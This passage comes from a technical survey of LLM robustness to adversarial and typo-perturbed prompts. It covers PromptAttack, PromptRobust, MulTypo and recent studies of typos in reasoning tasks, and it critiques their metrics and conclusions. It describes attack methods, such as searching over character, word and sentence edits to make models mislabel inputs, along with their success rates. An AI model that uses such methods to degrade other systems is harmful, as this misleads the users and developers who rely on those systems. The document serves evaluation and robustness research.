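Xu and colleagues conclude that sentence-level changes are the strongest. The evidence for this is weak when the request contains no examples. In those runs, the three sentence-level instructions averaged 11.7% and the three character-level ones 11.2%, and the instruction to change up to two letters scored higher than every sentence-level instruction.

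The full method tries all nine instructions on each sample and keeps a version that makes the model answer wrongly, if any does. With the added examples, this succeeded on 48.34% of samples for GPT-3.5. The AdvGLUE benchmark's success rate was 25.51%, but its examples were written to attack older models related to BERT, whereas PromptAttack's were written to attack GPT-3.5. The best single instruction reached only 17.0%, so most of the 48% comes from having nine attempts at each sample. This makes PromptAttack a form of search, though a much shorter one than PromptRobust's, and it took about two seconds per sample.

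### The fidelity filter

PromptAttack's objective is to change a sentence so that a classifier labels it differently while its meaning stays the same. These requirements conflict, because the easiest way to get a negative review labeled positive is to rewrite it as a positive review. A fidelity filter is meant to catch such cases. It rejects character- and word-level edits that change more than 15% of the words, and it requires all edits to reach a minimum BERTScore, which measures similarity by comparing two sentences word by word.

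To compute the score, a language model related to BERT turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. Each word in the original is then matched with the most similar word in the new version, and the other way round. If *v<sub>i</sub>* are the vectors of the *l* original words and *ṽ<sub>j</sub>* those of the *m* new ones, the score is

$$p=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\max_{j}\,v_i^{\top}\tilde v_j,\qquad q=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\,v_i^{\top}\tilde v_j,\qquad \text{BERTScore}=\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

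Adding content lowers *q*, and deleting content lowers *p* because some original words no longer have a good match. The minimum was between 0.924 and 0.938, depending on the task. When a version fails the filter, PromptAttack submits the original sample instead, which in practice counts as a failed attack.

Without the filter, the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 rises from 48.34% to 59.15%. On film reviews, the rate for the smaller of the two Llama 2 models tested (open models from Meta) rises from 48.39% to 99.86%. Xu and colleagues call the unfiltered rates meaningless, because an attack that changes a sample's meaning doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

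The filter has weaknesses. Its 15% limit applies to word-level edits but not sentence-level ones. A two-word edit can pass only if the sentence has at least 14 words, so short samples make word-level edits look weaker than they are. BERTScore can also stay high when a single added word, such as "not", reverses the meaning of a long sentence, because all the other words still have close matches.

Xu and colleagues' best-known example raises a similar doubt. GPT-3.5 correctly labeled as negative a review saying that the only excitement came when the credits rolled. When ":)" was added to the end, it answered "positive". The instruction had asked for extraneous characters, but a smiley conventionally signals pleasure, so it carries meaning that a random string doesn't. A person would probably read it as sarcasm here, so the model's answer is still wrong.

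### Checking and grading paraphrases

Golsefid checks paraphrases more thoroughly and also measures how far each one departs from the original. A language model generates several paraphrases, from mild to aggressive, of each of 100 grade-school mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. Each paraphrase must keep the numbers needed for the answer, a language model must classify it as entailing the original, and a language model acting as a judge must confirm that the content and the answer are unchanged.

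The entailment check tests only whether the paraphrase entails the original. It should therefore reject a paraphrase that has lost a detail, as PromptRobust's mathematics prompt did, but it can pass one that adds a detail, which the judge then has to catch. Both checks depend on language models, so Golsefid recommends comparing a sample of their decisions with people's decisions.

The same procedure produces misspellings, new layouts, irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the problem, and padding that fits the problem but isn't needed to solve it. Both kinds of added text read more like something a user might write than "and true is true" does. Across all types of change, 4,473 of 5,673 candidates passed the checks, including 573 paraphrases. Some types deliberately make the problem unanswerable.

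A request for an aggressive paraphrase may still produce a mild one, so Golsefid grades each text by the change it actually contains:

$$\text{change}=1-\frac{2M}{T}$$

*M* is the number of characters that match, in order, between the two texts, and *T* is their combined length. If each text has 100 characters and 80 of them match, the change is 1 − 160/200 = 0.2. Like edit distance, this doesn't measure meaning. Swapping the two halves of a text gives a change of about 0.5, even though the words stay the same.

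Golsefid tested four models: o4-mini and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google and Phi-4-mini from Microsoft. A model was said to collapse if its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original problems. None collapsed under paraphrase at any of five levels of severity. In a score that gives more weight to heavily changed problems, paraphrase lowered the models' results by between 1.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Added text made only GPT-4o mini collapse. Its score fell from 89.3% on the original problems to 68.3% with irrelevant sentences and 64.8% with padding.

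## Whether the perturbations resemble real user errors

PromptRobust perturbs prompts to mimic errors ordinary users might make. A realistic perturbed prompt must mean the same as the clean one and be something a person could write. For the benchmark's score to represent what users experience, people must also make errors that harmful fairly often. A prompt can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, "GrammXatically" is easy to understand but hard to type by accident.

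### Whether the edits keep the meaning

Zhu and colleagues had five human evaluators judge whether each of 100 randomly sampled adversarial prompts meant the same as its original. They left out the sentence-level methods because these only add text to the end of a prompt. They report that the evaluators judged at least 85% of the prompts to have kept their meaning, and conclude that the attacks are "realistic and meaningful". However, the caption of their chart gives 85% as the average over all evaluators and methods, so the rate for a single method may be lower.

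An earlier version of the study gives results for each method, based on five volunteers' judgments of 48 prompts per method. The table shows these results beside the average performance drop, which is the fraction of the clean prompt's score that the model loses.

| Method | Prompts accepted | Average drop, all prompts | Average drop without rejected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 94% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
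| DeepWordBug | 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| TextBugger | 80% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| BERT-Attack | 55% | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| TextFooler | 44% | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The two methods that did the most damage also had by far the lowest acceptance rates. This suggests that the models may simply have followed instructions that no longer said the same thing. Zhu and colleagues therefore recalculated the drops without the rejected prompts, with the results in the last column. (The final paper also gives overall averages of 0.33 for BERT-Attack and 0.31 for TextFooler before filtering, probably because those include GPT-4. The filtered figures match the older set of models.)

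Removing the rejected prompts made only a modest difference. If the evaluators rejected 45% of BERT-Attack's prompts, as in the earlier study, the rejected ones must have had an average drop of about 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the accepted ones. The largest change was on a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, where BERT-Attack's drop fell from 0.56 to 0.45. A sample of 100 prompts couldn't have included enough rejections to cause changes of this size, so the recalculation presumably used a larger set of judgements.

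The strength of this evidence depends on how strict the evaluators were. They rejected a prompt in which "choose between 'positive' and 'negative'" had become "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'". But they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a version of "Resolve the following mathematical question associated with". TextFooler similarly changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address". Someone who knows that a mathematics problem comes next can guess the intention, but the words no longer express it.

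The evaluators also saw the original beside each perturbed prompt, which made guessing easier. The model received only the perturbed prompt. A stricter test would show people only the perturbed prompt and ask them to state the task.

The wording of the question put to human evaluators also matters. Morris and colleagues note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that earlier studies often asked people how "similar" two texts were. People may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. PromptRobust used a better question, asking its evaluators whether the meaning was the same.

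### Whether a person would write them

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) summarizes four requirements that Morris and colleagues set for a realistic adversarial text. The edit must keep the meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original at the character level, and not look suspicious in context. For example, a synonym from Shakespeare's English would look suspicious in a modern academic paper.

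These requirements suit an attacker who wants to escape notice. A simulated user doesn't need to meet all of them, because real users make grammatical errors and leave obvious typos. The simulated mistakes should instead have a plausible human cause, such as a finger hitting the wrong key.

Many word replacements have no such cause. One of PromptRobust's prompts begins "As a knowledgeable everybody" and later includes "prescribes your rebuttal to the multiple-choice item". An English learner might choose a wrong word, but is unlikely to choose these. The evaluators rejected this prompt for its meaning. They accepted the grammar prompt containing "deciRe", "grammXatically" and "respoOnding", although typing each word requires pressing Shift partway through. This shows that the typos are readable, which is weak evidence that users would make them.

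PromptRobust's attacks also never change "positive" or "negative" in a sentiment prompt, "translation" in a translation prompt, or any solved examples. This helps keep the prompt valid, but a hurried user can misspell "negative" as easily as any other word of that length, so the search can miss some of the most harmful typos a real person might make.

Real users also make mistakes that typo generators can't reproduce and spellcheckers can't fix, such as leaving out important facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) describes the problems of people who go to court without a lawyer. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, chief judges and court clerks reported that these people's submissions were often hard to read, left out important information or buried the main facts in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online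 court, members of the public did worse than trained lawyers at reporting the legally relevant details when both wrote claims based on the same facts.

### A typo generator based on how people type

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tried to make random typos more realistic. Their generator, MulTypo, covers 12 languages and uses each language's keyboard layout. It adds typos one at a time:

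1. Choose a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because longer words attract more typos.
2. Choose a letter in the word. The first letter has a weight of zero, because people rarely mistype the start of a word. The weights then rise evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last.
3. Choose the type of error. Replacing, deleting and swapping letters have a probability of 28.25% each. Inserting one has a probability of 15.25%, since an earlier study of keystroke logs had found it less common.
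4. Apply the keyboard rules. A replacement or inserted letter comes from the key immediately to the left or right. Two letters can swap places only if different hands type them, because such errors often happen when the hands get out of step.
5. Halve the word's chance of selection and repeat until the text has the required number of typos.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the four errors with the sentence "Colorless green ideas smell furiously". The first typo has a 23.6% chance of falling on "Colorless" and a 17.6% chance of falling on "ideas". A typo in "ideas" hits the final "s" a third of the time, and replacing that letter gives "ideaa" or "idead".

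MulTypo's rules exclude several typos from the other studies. MulTypo could produce "expkains", since K is next to L, but not "meltde", because the left hand types both "e" and "d". It also couldn't produce PromptRobust's "iestructor" or "answex", whose wrong letters are far from the right ones on the keyboard. But the rule about hands assumes ten-finger typing, so it may be less accurate for people who type with two fingers.

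MulTypo models only physical keyboards. Typing on a phone produces different errors, and autocorrect can turn a typo into a correctly spelled word the user didn't mean. Wrong words could plausibly get into a prompt this way, but they would tend to be spelled like the intended word rather than be synonyms of it. MulTypo also doesn't cover Chinese, which people usually type by spelling out the sound and picking a character from a list.

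### The evidence that these typos look human

Zhao and colleagues had at least 15 people per language judge 30 sentences with typos as natural or unnatural. MulTypo had added the typos to half of the sentences, and a simpler generator that makes the same four types of error but ignores the keyboard layout had added them to the other half. In English, participants judged an average of 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the other 15. MulTypo had a statistically significant advantage in every one of the 12 languages except Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the simpler generator scored 6.6.

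This result is less convincing than it looks, because the instructions included errors influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys as an example of natural typos. The two generators differ in exactly this respect, so participants may have followed the instructions rather than judged from their own experience. A further test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge also favoured MulTypo, but it used the same instructions.

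The test also included no genuine human typos, so it's unclear whether 10 out of 15 is a good score. Real errors might have scored 10 or 14. The number of typos probably lowered the scores as well. A third of the sentences had typos amounting to 10% of their words, a third 40% and a third 70%, and people found the sentences less natural as the rate increased. These rates are experimental settings and don't show how often people mistype a prompt.

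A second test did use real errors, taken from WikiTypos, a collection that pairs mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history with their corrections. Zhao and colleagues inserted these mistakes into five sets of test questions in four languages and gave the questions to a small Gemma model from Google. They did the same with typos from the two generators. If MulTypo's errors are realistic, they should do about as much harm as Wikipedia's.

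In Zhao and colleagues' results, the model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate, so MulTypo's typos were usually less harmful than those from WikiTypos or the simpler generator. These figures don't support their conclusion that MulTypo's results generally fall between those of the other two. On mathematics problems, MulTypo and WikiTypos gave almost equal scores at a typo rate of 10% (53.8 and 53.3), but at 40% the scores were 42.7 and 36.2. The simpler generator gave lower scores at both rates (46.9 and 26.0).

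So MulTypo may underestimate the effect of real errors. But WikiTypos contains some edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, and these could account for some of the extra harm. Its real mistakes are also limited to those that the writer missed and someone later corrected. People typing a question into a chatbot may make different mistakes and leave more of them uncorrected. Finally, two sets of errors can do equal harm without being similar, so even matching scores would be only indirect evidence that the simulated errors are realistic.

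### When a typo changes a number

MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words, because changing a number can change the question. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the errors slightly less realistic.

Suppose a problem asks how far a train travels in two hours at 60 miles an hour. If a typo changes 60 to 70, the correct answer changes from 120 miles to 140. A model that answers 140 has solved the problem it received, but a tester who still uses the original answer will mark it wrong. No reader could recover the intended number, because 70 miles an hour is also a plausible speed. If the typo is instead "6o", with the letter "o" in place of the zero, most people will still read it as 60, so a wrong answer counts against the model.

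In their 2026 study of reasoning questions, Zhu and colleagues report that corrupted numbers dominate the failures on grade-school mathematics. These failures show a weakness in the model only if the original number can still be recovered. A tester can check this by working out the answer to each altered problem and marking the model correct if it gives that answer.

Leaving numbers out also has a drawback, because people do mistype them. A misspelled number word, such as "sevem", is usually readable, so MulTypo's rule removes some fair tests along with the unfair ones. A test of how often users get the answer they wanted should include even the change from 60 to 70. It would then measure the combined reliability of the user and the model.

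### The worst case and the average user

Even a perfectly believable typo may be rare. The average loss that users experience depends on how likely each error is:

$$\text{expected loss}=\sum_{\delta}p(\delta)\,L(\delta)$$

Here *L*(δ) is the loss that the edit δ causes, and *p*(δ) is the probability that a user makes it. The possible edits include no change, which has a loss of zero. A search maximizes *L*(δ) within the rules without using *p*(δ), so an error that one user in a million makes counts as much as one that one user in ten makes, if both cause the same loss.

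The expected loss from users' typos can be much smaller than the loss found by a search, as the earlier example of film reviews shows. The search found "Clsasify this review by setniment", which reduced the number of correct answers per 100 reviews from 90 to 66, a loss of 24. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people type the instruction. Of these, 900 make no mistake, 99 make typos that reduce the number of correct answers by four on average, and one makes exactly the pair of typos that the search found. The expected loss is (99 × 4 + 1 × 24) / 1,000 = 0.42 correct answers per 100 reviews.

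The position of the typos matters as well as their spelling. In PromptRobust's mathematics prompt, DeepWordBug put its two typos in "instructor" and "answer". If MulTypo added two typos to the same prompt, they would fall on those two words about once in 48 attempts.

Some of Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the search accounts for much of the harm. They took the most harmful prompts found by attacking one model and gave them to another. TextBugger's edits lowered ChatGPT's score by an average of 14% when the search had targeted ChatGPT, but by only 4% when it had targeted Flan-T5-large, a small Google model. For DeepWordBug, the drops were 8% and zero. Typos chosen for their effect on another model probably give a better idea of what an ordinary typo does to ChatGPT, though they aren't a random sample.

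BERT-Attack's replacements kept more of their effect, with drops of 34% and 18%. This may be because some of them change the instruction, as "calculate the sum" does, which would mislead any model that follows the new wording.

Lou and Shin cite PromptRobust for the claim that minor perturbations "such as typos or grammatical errors" can lower performance by roughly 20% to 33%. Only the 20% figure is for misspellings; the 33% is for replaced words. Both come from searches for harmful changes, and can easily be mistaken for the effects of ordinary errors. Lou and Shin want to know how well models serve people without lawyers, which they argue depends on the lower bound of performance. The lower bound they describe is performance on the prompts these people actually write, so measuring it would require a collection of those prompts rather than a search for harmful spellings.

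A search for harmful errors can still be reassuring if the worst ones it finds lower the score only slightly. The average drop from users' errors can't exceed the worst case, as long as users make only errors that the search allows. The misspelling attacks lowered the score of UL2, another Google model, by only 3% to 4%, so ordinary typos in the same prompts probably lower it by no more than that. They could lower it further, because a greedy search can miss the most harmful edit.

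Zhu and colleagues test prompts because one prompt serves many samples. This reuse also makes rare errors more serious. Suppose the 1,000 people in the example are developers, and each runs the instruction on a million reviews. The average loss is still 0.42 correct answers per 100 reviews, but the average doesn't show that one developer loses 240,000 correct answers.

This is a good reason to look beyond the average, but developers, unlike most chatbot users, can protect themselves by testing the prompt on a few hundred labeled reviews before using it on a million. The test covers the exact wording they intend to use, including any typos.

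## How much performance models lose

### The performance drop rate

The models and tasks in PromptRobust start from very different scores, so Zhu and colleagues report each loss as a share of the starting score. They call this the performance drop rate (PDR):

$$\text{PDR}=1-\frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}M\big(f_{\theta}([A(P),x]),\,y\big)}{\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}M\big(f_{\theta}([P,x]),\,y\big)}$$

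*P* is the clean prompt, *A*(*P*) is the perturbed one, and *M* is the score for a single answer. In classification, *M* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In reading comprehension and translation, *M* measures overlap with a reference answer, so it can also fall between 0 and 1.

In the earlier film review example, two typos reduced the number of correct answers from 90 to 66. The PDR is 1 − 66/90, or about 0.27. A PDR of 0 means no change, 1 means the model lost its entire score, and a negative value means the perturbed prompt worked better than the clean one.

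Dividing by the clean score makes the PDR hard to interpret when that score is low. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, has a PDR of 0.83 on SST-2, where the model must label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its average score with clean prompts was only 21%, while guessing would give about 50%. If Vicuna had always given one of the two labels, it would have mislabelled 79% of the sentences. More likely, it often gave no valid label. Losing 83% of its clean score would leave it with about 4%, a fall that reflects how often it produced an answer the benchmark could count more than how well it judged sentiment.

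Guessing also distorts the PDR of good models. Suppose a model's accuracy on a two-choice test falls from 90% to 50%. It may now be guessing on every question, yet its PDR is only 0.44. On a mathematics test with open answers, where guessing gets almost nothing, the same loss of ability would give a PDR near 1. A fairer comparison subtracts the score that guessing would give:

$$\text{chance-adjusted loss}=\frac{\text{clean}-\text{perturbed}}{\text{clean}-\text{chance}}$$

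For the two-choice test, this gives (90 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 1. The adjustment fails when the clean score is close to chance, and it makes no sense for Vicuna's 21%.

Finally, the PDR can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If a model's score rises from 2% to 40%, the PDR is −19, and one such case can outweigh dozens of ordinary losses in an average.

### What PromptRobust found in 2023

Zhu and colleagues began with nine models and dropped three that did badly even with clean prompts. One of these, Dolly-6B, scored 0.53% on a two-class test of whether two questions are duplicates. The table shows the average PDR of the remaining six models on 13 datasets, which cover sentiment, grammar, duplicate sentences, inference, general knowledge, reading, translation and mathematics. The last column averages the published results of four models, leaving out Vicuna and Llama 2, whose scores with clean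 prompts were far below chance on several tests.

| Method | Average PDR | Standard deviation | Average without Vicuna and Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (misspellings) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| TextFooler (replaced words) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Attack (replaced words) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| CheckList (added random string) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
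| StressTest (added tautology) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Translation and back | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Replacing words lowered scores the most, although human evaluators in an earlier version of the study rejected about half of those prompts because the meaning had changed. Misspellings lowered scores by about a fifth when the two weak models are included, and by about 7% to 8% when they are excluded.

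Zhu and colleagues put the average drop for word-level attacks at 39% in their introduction but 33% in their results. The results support the lower figure, which is BERT-Attack's average. The second decimal place of the published averages is also not very reliable. For example, the plain mean of the 13 dataset results for TextBugger is 0.26, not the published 0.21.

The standard deviations are at least as large as the averages. A PDR can't exceed 1, so an average of 0.21 with a deviation of 0.30 suggests that many of the altered prompts barely reduced performance while some nearly eliminated it. Much of this spread comes from differences between models. Vicuna's average PDR was 0.69 and Llama 2's was 0.51, against 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.13 for Flan-T5-large and 0.08 for UL2. The loss also varies by task. Adding a tautology lowered performance by 25% on a test for duplicate sentences but by 2%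 on reading comprehension.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the average PDR from 0.33–0.34 to 0.21, and on one translation dataset from about 0.16 to 0.04. The attacks left the examples untouched, so a model could still work out the task and the answer format from them when the instruction was damaged. Giving the model a role, as in "As a mathematics instructor", made almost no difference on average.

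### Transfer between models, and GPT-4

Prompts also lost much of their effect when passed on to models other than ChatGPT. BERT-Attack lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 21% when it searched against that model, but by only 5% when it searched against ChatGPT. For UL2 the figures were 16% and 8%. When Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna prompts built against Flan-T5-large, BERT-Attack's average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. That average more likely comes from a few clean scores near zero, which turn modest gains into enormous negative values, than from the attack generally more than doubling Vicuna's score.

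GPT-4 received only prompts built against ChatGPT. Its average PDR of 0.08 equals that of UL2, the most robust of the other models, but UL2 faced prompts chosen to lower its own performance. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have done well because the prompts transferred poorly from ChatGPT.

They also gave GPT-4 adversarial prompts together with the perturbed samples of AdvGLUE. With clean prompts, GPT-4 averaged 81.5% on ordinary samples and 66.9% on AdvGLUE's. DeepWordBug's prompts lowered the second score only to 64.3%, while TextFooler's lowered it to 10.7%. The results for the four two-class tests are stranger than the averages:

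| Prompt | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Question answered by sentence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.5% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 66.2% | 61.5% | 61.5% | 72.8% |
| TextFooler | 2.0% | 1.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.3% | 71.6% |
| Translation and back | 0.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 42.0% |

A model that could no longer do these tasks but still chose one of the two labels would score around 50%. Scores of 0% to 4% therefore suggest that GPT-4 gave answers outside the allowed labels, which the benchmark marks as wrong. The scores alone don't show what GPT-4 wrote, and a changed instruction could also have reversed the labels. But Zhu and colleagues quote one reply outside the allowed labels, "None of the above choices", which followed a misspelled prompt in one of their sentiment tests.

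If the inference is right, the low scores measure a failure to follow the format. Such failures still matter to a developer whose software expects one of two words, but they don't show that GPT-4 misjudged the sentiment. Counting invalid answers separately from wrong ones would show whether the inference is right.

### Random typos in reasoning questions

The models in PromptRobust are now several generations old. The most detailed results for newer models come from a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, a different team from PromptRobust's despite the shared surname. They tested instruction-tuned versions of four open models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. The four benchmarks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (two-choice questions about everyday physics), HellaSwag (choosing the best of four continuations of a text) and GSM8K (grade-school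 maths problems).

The experiments used 1,000 questions sampled from each benchmark, with 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words perturbed by keyboard noise, letter swaps or fillers. The models always chose the most probable next token, so randomness did not affect their answers.

Qwen3.5-9B had the highest clean score on GSM8K, 0.845. With typos in 10% of the words, its score fell to 0.706 under keyboard noise and 0.569 under swaps, but only to 0.840 with fillers. The PDRs are 0.16, 0.33 and 0.01. The next table shows the average of the four models' published accuracies at the same rate. Its last two columns give the chance-adjusted loss, with chance set at 0.5 for BoolQ and PIQA, 0.25 for HellaSwag and 0 for GSM8K.

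| Benchmark | Clean | Keyboard noise | Swaps | Fillers | Adjusted loss, keyboard | Adjusted loss, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.859 | 0.767 | 0.787 | 0.858 | 26% | 20% |
| PIQA | 0.797 | 0.633 | 0.634 | 0.790 | 55% | 55% |
| HellaSwag | 0.616 | 0.480 | 0.467 | 0.618 | 37% | 41% |
| GSM8K | 0.686 | 0.557 | 0.444 | 0.682 | 19% | 35% |

Fillers did almost no harm however often they appeared, even though they lengthen the text. Typos did more harm as they became more frequent. At a typo rate of 30%, average accuracy across the benchmarks fell from 0.74 on clean text to below 0.40.

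Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable, because GSM8K shows the steepest fall. This holds for raw losses from swaps and for high typo rates, but not in general. With typos in 5% of the words, average accuracy on GSM8K was 0.619 for keyboard noise and 0.549 for swaps. At the 30% rate, the two figures were only 0.191 and 0.112. But GSM8K also has the furthest to fall, because guessing earns nothing on it. Under keyboard noise at the 30% rate, the four models averaged 0.49 on PIQA, which is no better than chance, while on GSM8K they kept more than a quarter of their clean score. At the 10% rate, PIQA has the largest loss for both kinds of typo after adjusting for guessing, and under keyboard noise it also has the largest loss in percentage points.

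Mistral scored 0.454 on PIQA under keyboard noise at the 30% rate, clearly below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options. As with GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, some answers may have named neither option, in which case part of the loss on PIQA also comes from the format of the answers.

### Larger models, other scripts and repeated runs

The researchers also tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 questions per benchmark. Typos in 10% of the words lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 1 point under keyboard noise and 13 points under swaps, but its BoolQ score barely changed. On harder algebra problems, accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.62 under keyboard noise, 0.60 under swaps and 0.64 with fillers. A 4-point difference on 100 problems is well within chance, so the fillers may have had no effect. Other kinds of noise had little effect on the model. On a separate set of GSM8K problems, it scored 0.95 without noise,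 0.93 to 0.94 when words were replaced by others that sound the same, as in faulty dictation, and 0.91 to 0.93 when letters were confused as they are in scanned text.

On Chinese mathematics problems, keyboard noise lowered the 70B model's score by 30 points (from 0.94 to 0.64), and swaps lowered it by 13. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect isn't limited to Latin scripts. However, their Chinese version of keyboard noise replaces a character with one that has a nearby Unicode number. Someone who types Chinese by its sound would have no reason to make that mistake, so the result shows the effect of wrong characters but not how much ordinary Chinese typing errors would lower the score.

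The loss also varies greatly between experiments in the same study, which is another reason for caution. Each row below shows Llama-3.1-8B's loss on GSM8K at a typo rate of 10%.

| Experiment | Loss from keyboard noise | Loss from swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Main results, 1,000 problems | 18 points | 28 points |
| Controlled comparison, 500 problems | 5 points | 1 point |
| Starting point for tests of repairs, 100 problems | 16 points | 14 points |
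| Starting points for two interventions, 100 problems each | 38 points | 34 points |

The runs with 100 problems could differ by 10 points or more through chance alone. Chance can't explain the first two rows, because their samples are too large. Zhu and colleagues mention that their repair experiments used different subsets of questions and different prompt templates, and something similar may explain the other differences. A statement such as "typos in 10% of the words lowered Llama's score by 18 points" therefore describes one set-up.

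### Whether reasoning before answering helps

A model that works through a problem before answering has a chance to notice a typo and recover the intended word. Zhu and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, with its reasoning mode switched off and with it set to high. They used 100 questions per benchmark and typos in 10% of the words. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

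| Benchmark | Keyboard, no reasoning | Keyboard, reasoning | Swaps, no reasoning | Swaps, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −11 | −19 | −1 | −3 |
| PIQA | −16 | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| HellaSwag | −6 | −23 | +3 | −8 |
| GSM8K | −4 | −9 | −15 | −23 |
| Average | −9.3 | −14.7 | −5.0 | −8.7 |

The averages on clean prompts were nearly equal, at 0.908 without reasoning and 0.905 with it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases the performance loss, perhaps because an early misreading carries into later steps.

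The sample is too small to establish this. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 0.77 on 100 questions therefore has a standard error of 4.2 points. Averaging four benchmarks reduces the error to between 1.4 and 2.1 points. Assuming the four averages (clean and keyboard noise, with and without reasoning) are independent, the 95% interval for the loss is about 5 to 14 points without reasoning and about 10 to 20 points with it. Typos clearly hurt GPT-5.4 in both modes, but the extra loss with reasoning, about 5.5 points, has an interval of roughly −1 to 12, which includes zero.

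The true interval is probably narrower, because the same questions appear to have been used in every condition. Comparing results question by question would remove some of the noise, but this requires the individual answers. The pattern also varies by benchmark. Reasoning was associated with larger losses on three of the four, but with smaller losses on PIQA for both kinds of typo. HellaSwag alone accounts for most of the difference under keyboard noise.

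Zhu and colleagues also describe GPT-5.4 with reasoning as having the largest keyboard loss of any model they tested. It lost 14.7 points, but Llama-3.1-8B lost almost as many, 14.6, from a much lower clean average of 0.696. Llama's PDR is therefore higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.16 for GPT-5.4.

The size of a loss can be misleading. When asked for only an answer, GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.42 on clean GSM8K problems and 0.40 with swaps. When asked to reason step by step, it scored 0.90 and 0.70. Reasoning raised the loss from 2 points to 20, but a user whose question contains typos would still get far more correct answers with it. For GPT-5.4 under keyboard noise, however, the reasoning mode had both the larger loss and the lower final accuracy, 0.758 against 0.815.

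### Results across languages and sizes

Zhao and colleagues used their keyboard-based generator, MulTypo, to test 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. Nine were base models, trained only to continue text, and nine were their instruction-tuned versions. The tasks were inference, reading comprehension, general knowledge, mathematics and translation, in up to 12 languages. Unlike PromptRobust, the study left the task instructions clean and put typos only in the samples and solved examples.

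The average loss at a typo rate of 10% was modest. This table shows the loss as a share of the clean score for the instruction-tuned models.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost a smaller share of their performance than smaller ones, but Qwen showed no such trend. Losses varied more across tasks. Qwen's score on inference barely changed at a typo rate of 10%. Its mathematics score fell from around 40 to around 27 at a rate of 70%, far more typos than most people make. Qwen also lost accuracy on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, in most of the five languages tested.

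Losses also varied by language. In English, typos in 10% of the words lowered Qwen's score by 5.6% and OLMo's by 3.0%, while Gemma's rose by 2.0%. Losses were often larger in languages with other scripts, reaching 17.5% for Qwen in Bengali and 15.8% for OLMo in Russian. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models lose less in languages where they have seen more text and the script is familiar. Russian doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because Gemma lost 11.9% in it even though there is plenty of Russian text to train on.

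Losses are also small on English multiple-choice questions. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four benchmarks. It altered, duplicated or removed a letter in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and left the answer choices unchanged. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four choices per question, altering letters lowered scores by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points when 10% of the words were affected and by 3.4 to 10.6 points when 50% were. At the 50% rate, duplicating letters lowered scores about half as much as altering them, probably because "nnext" is easier to recognize than "nezt".

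Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost the most, falling from 68.65% to 58.05%. This is a drop of 10.6 percentage points, or 15% of the clean score, though Kodavali and Singh call it a 10.6% drop. They suggest, but didn't test, that Phi models are vulnerable because their training relies on synthetic and filtered text, which contains few typos.

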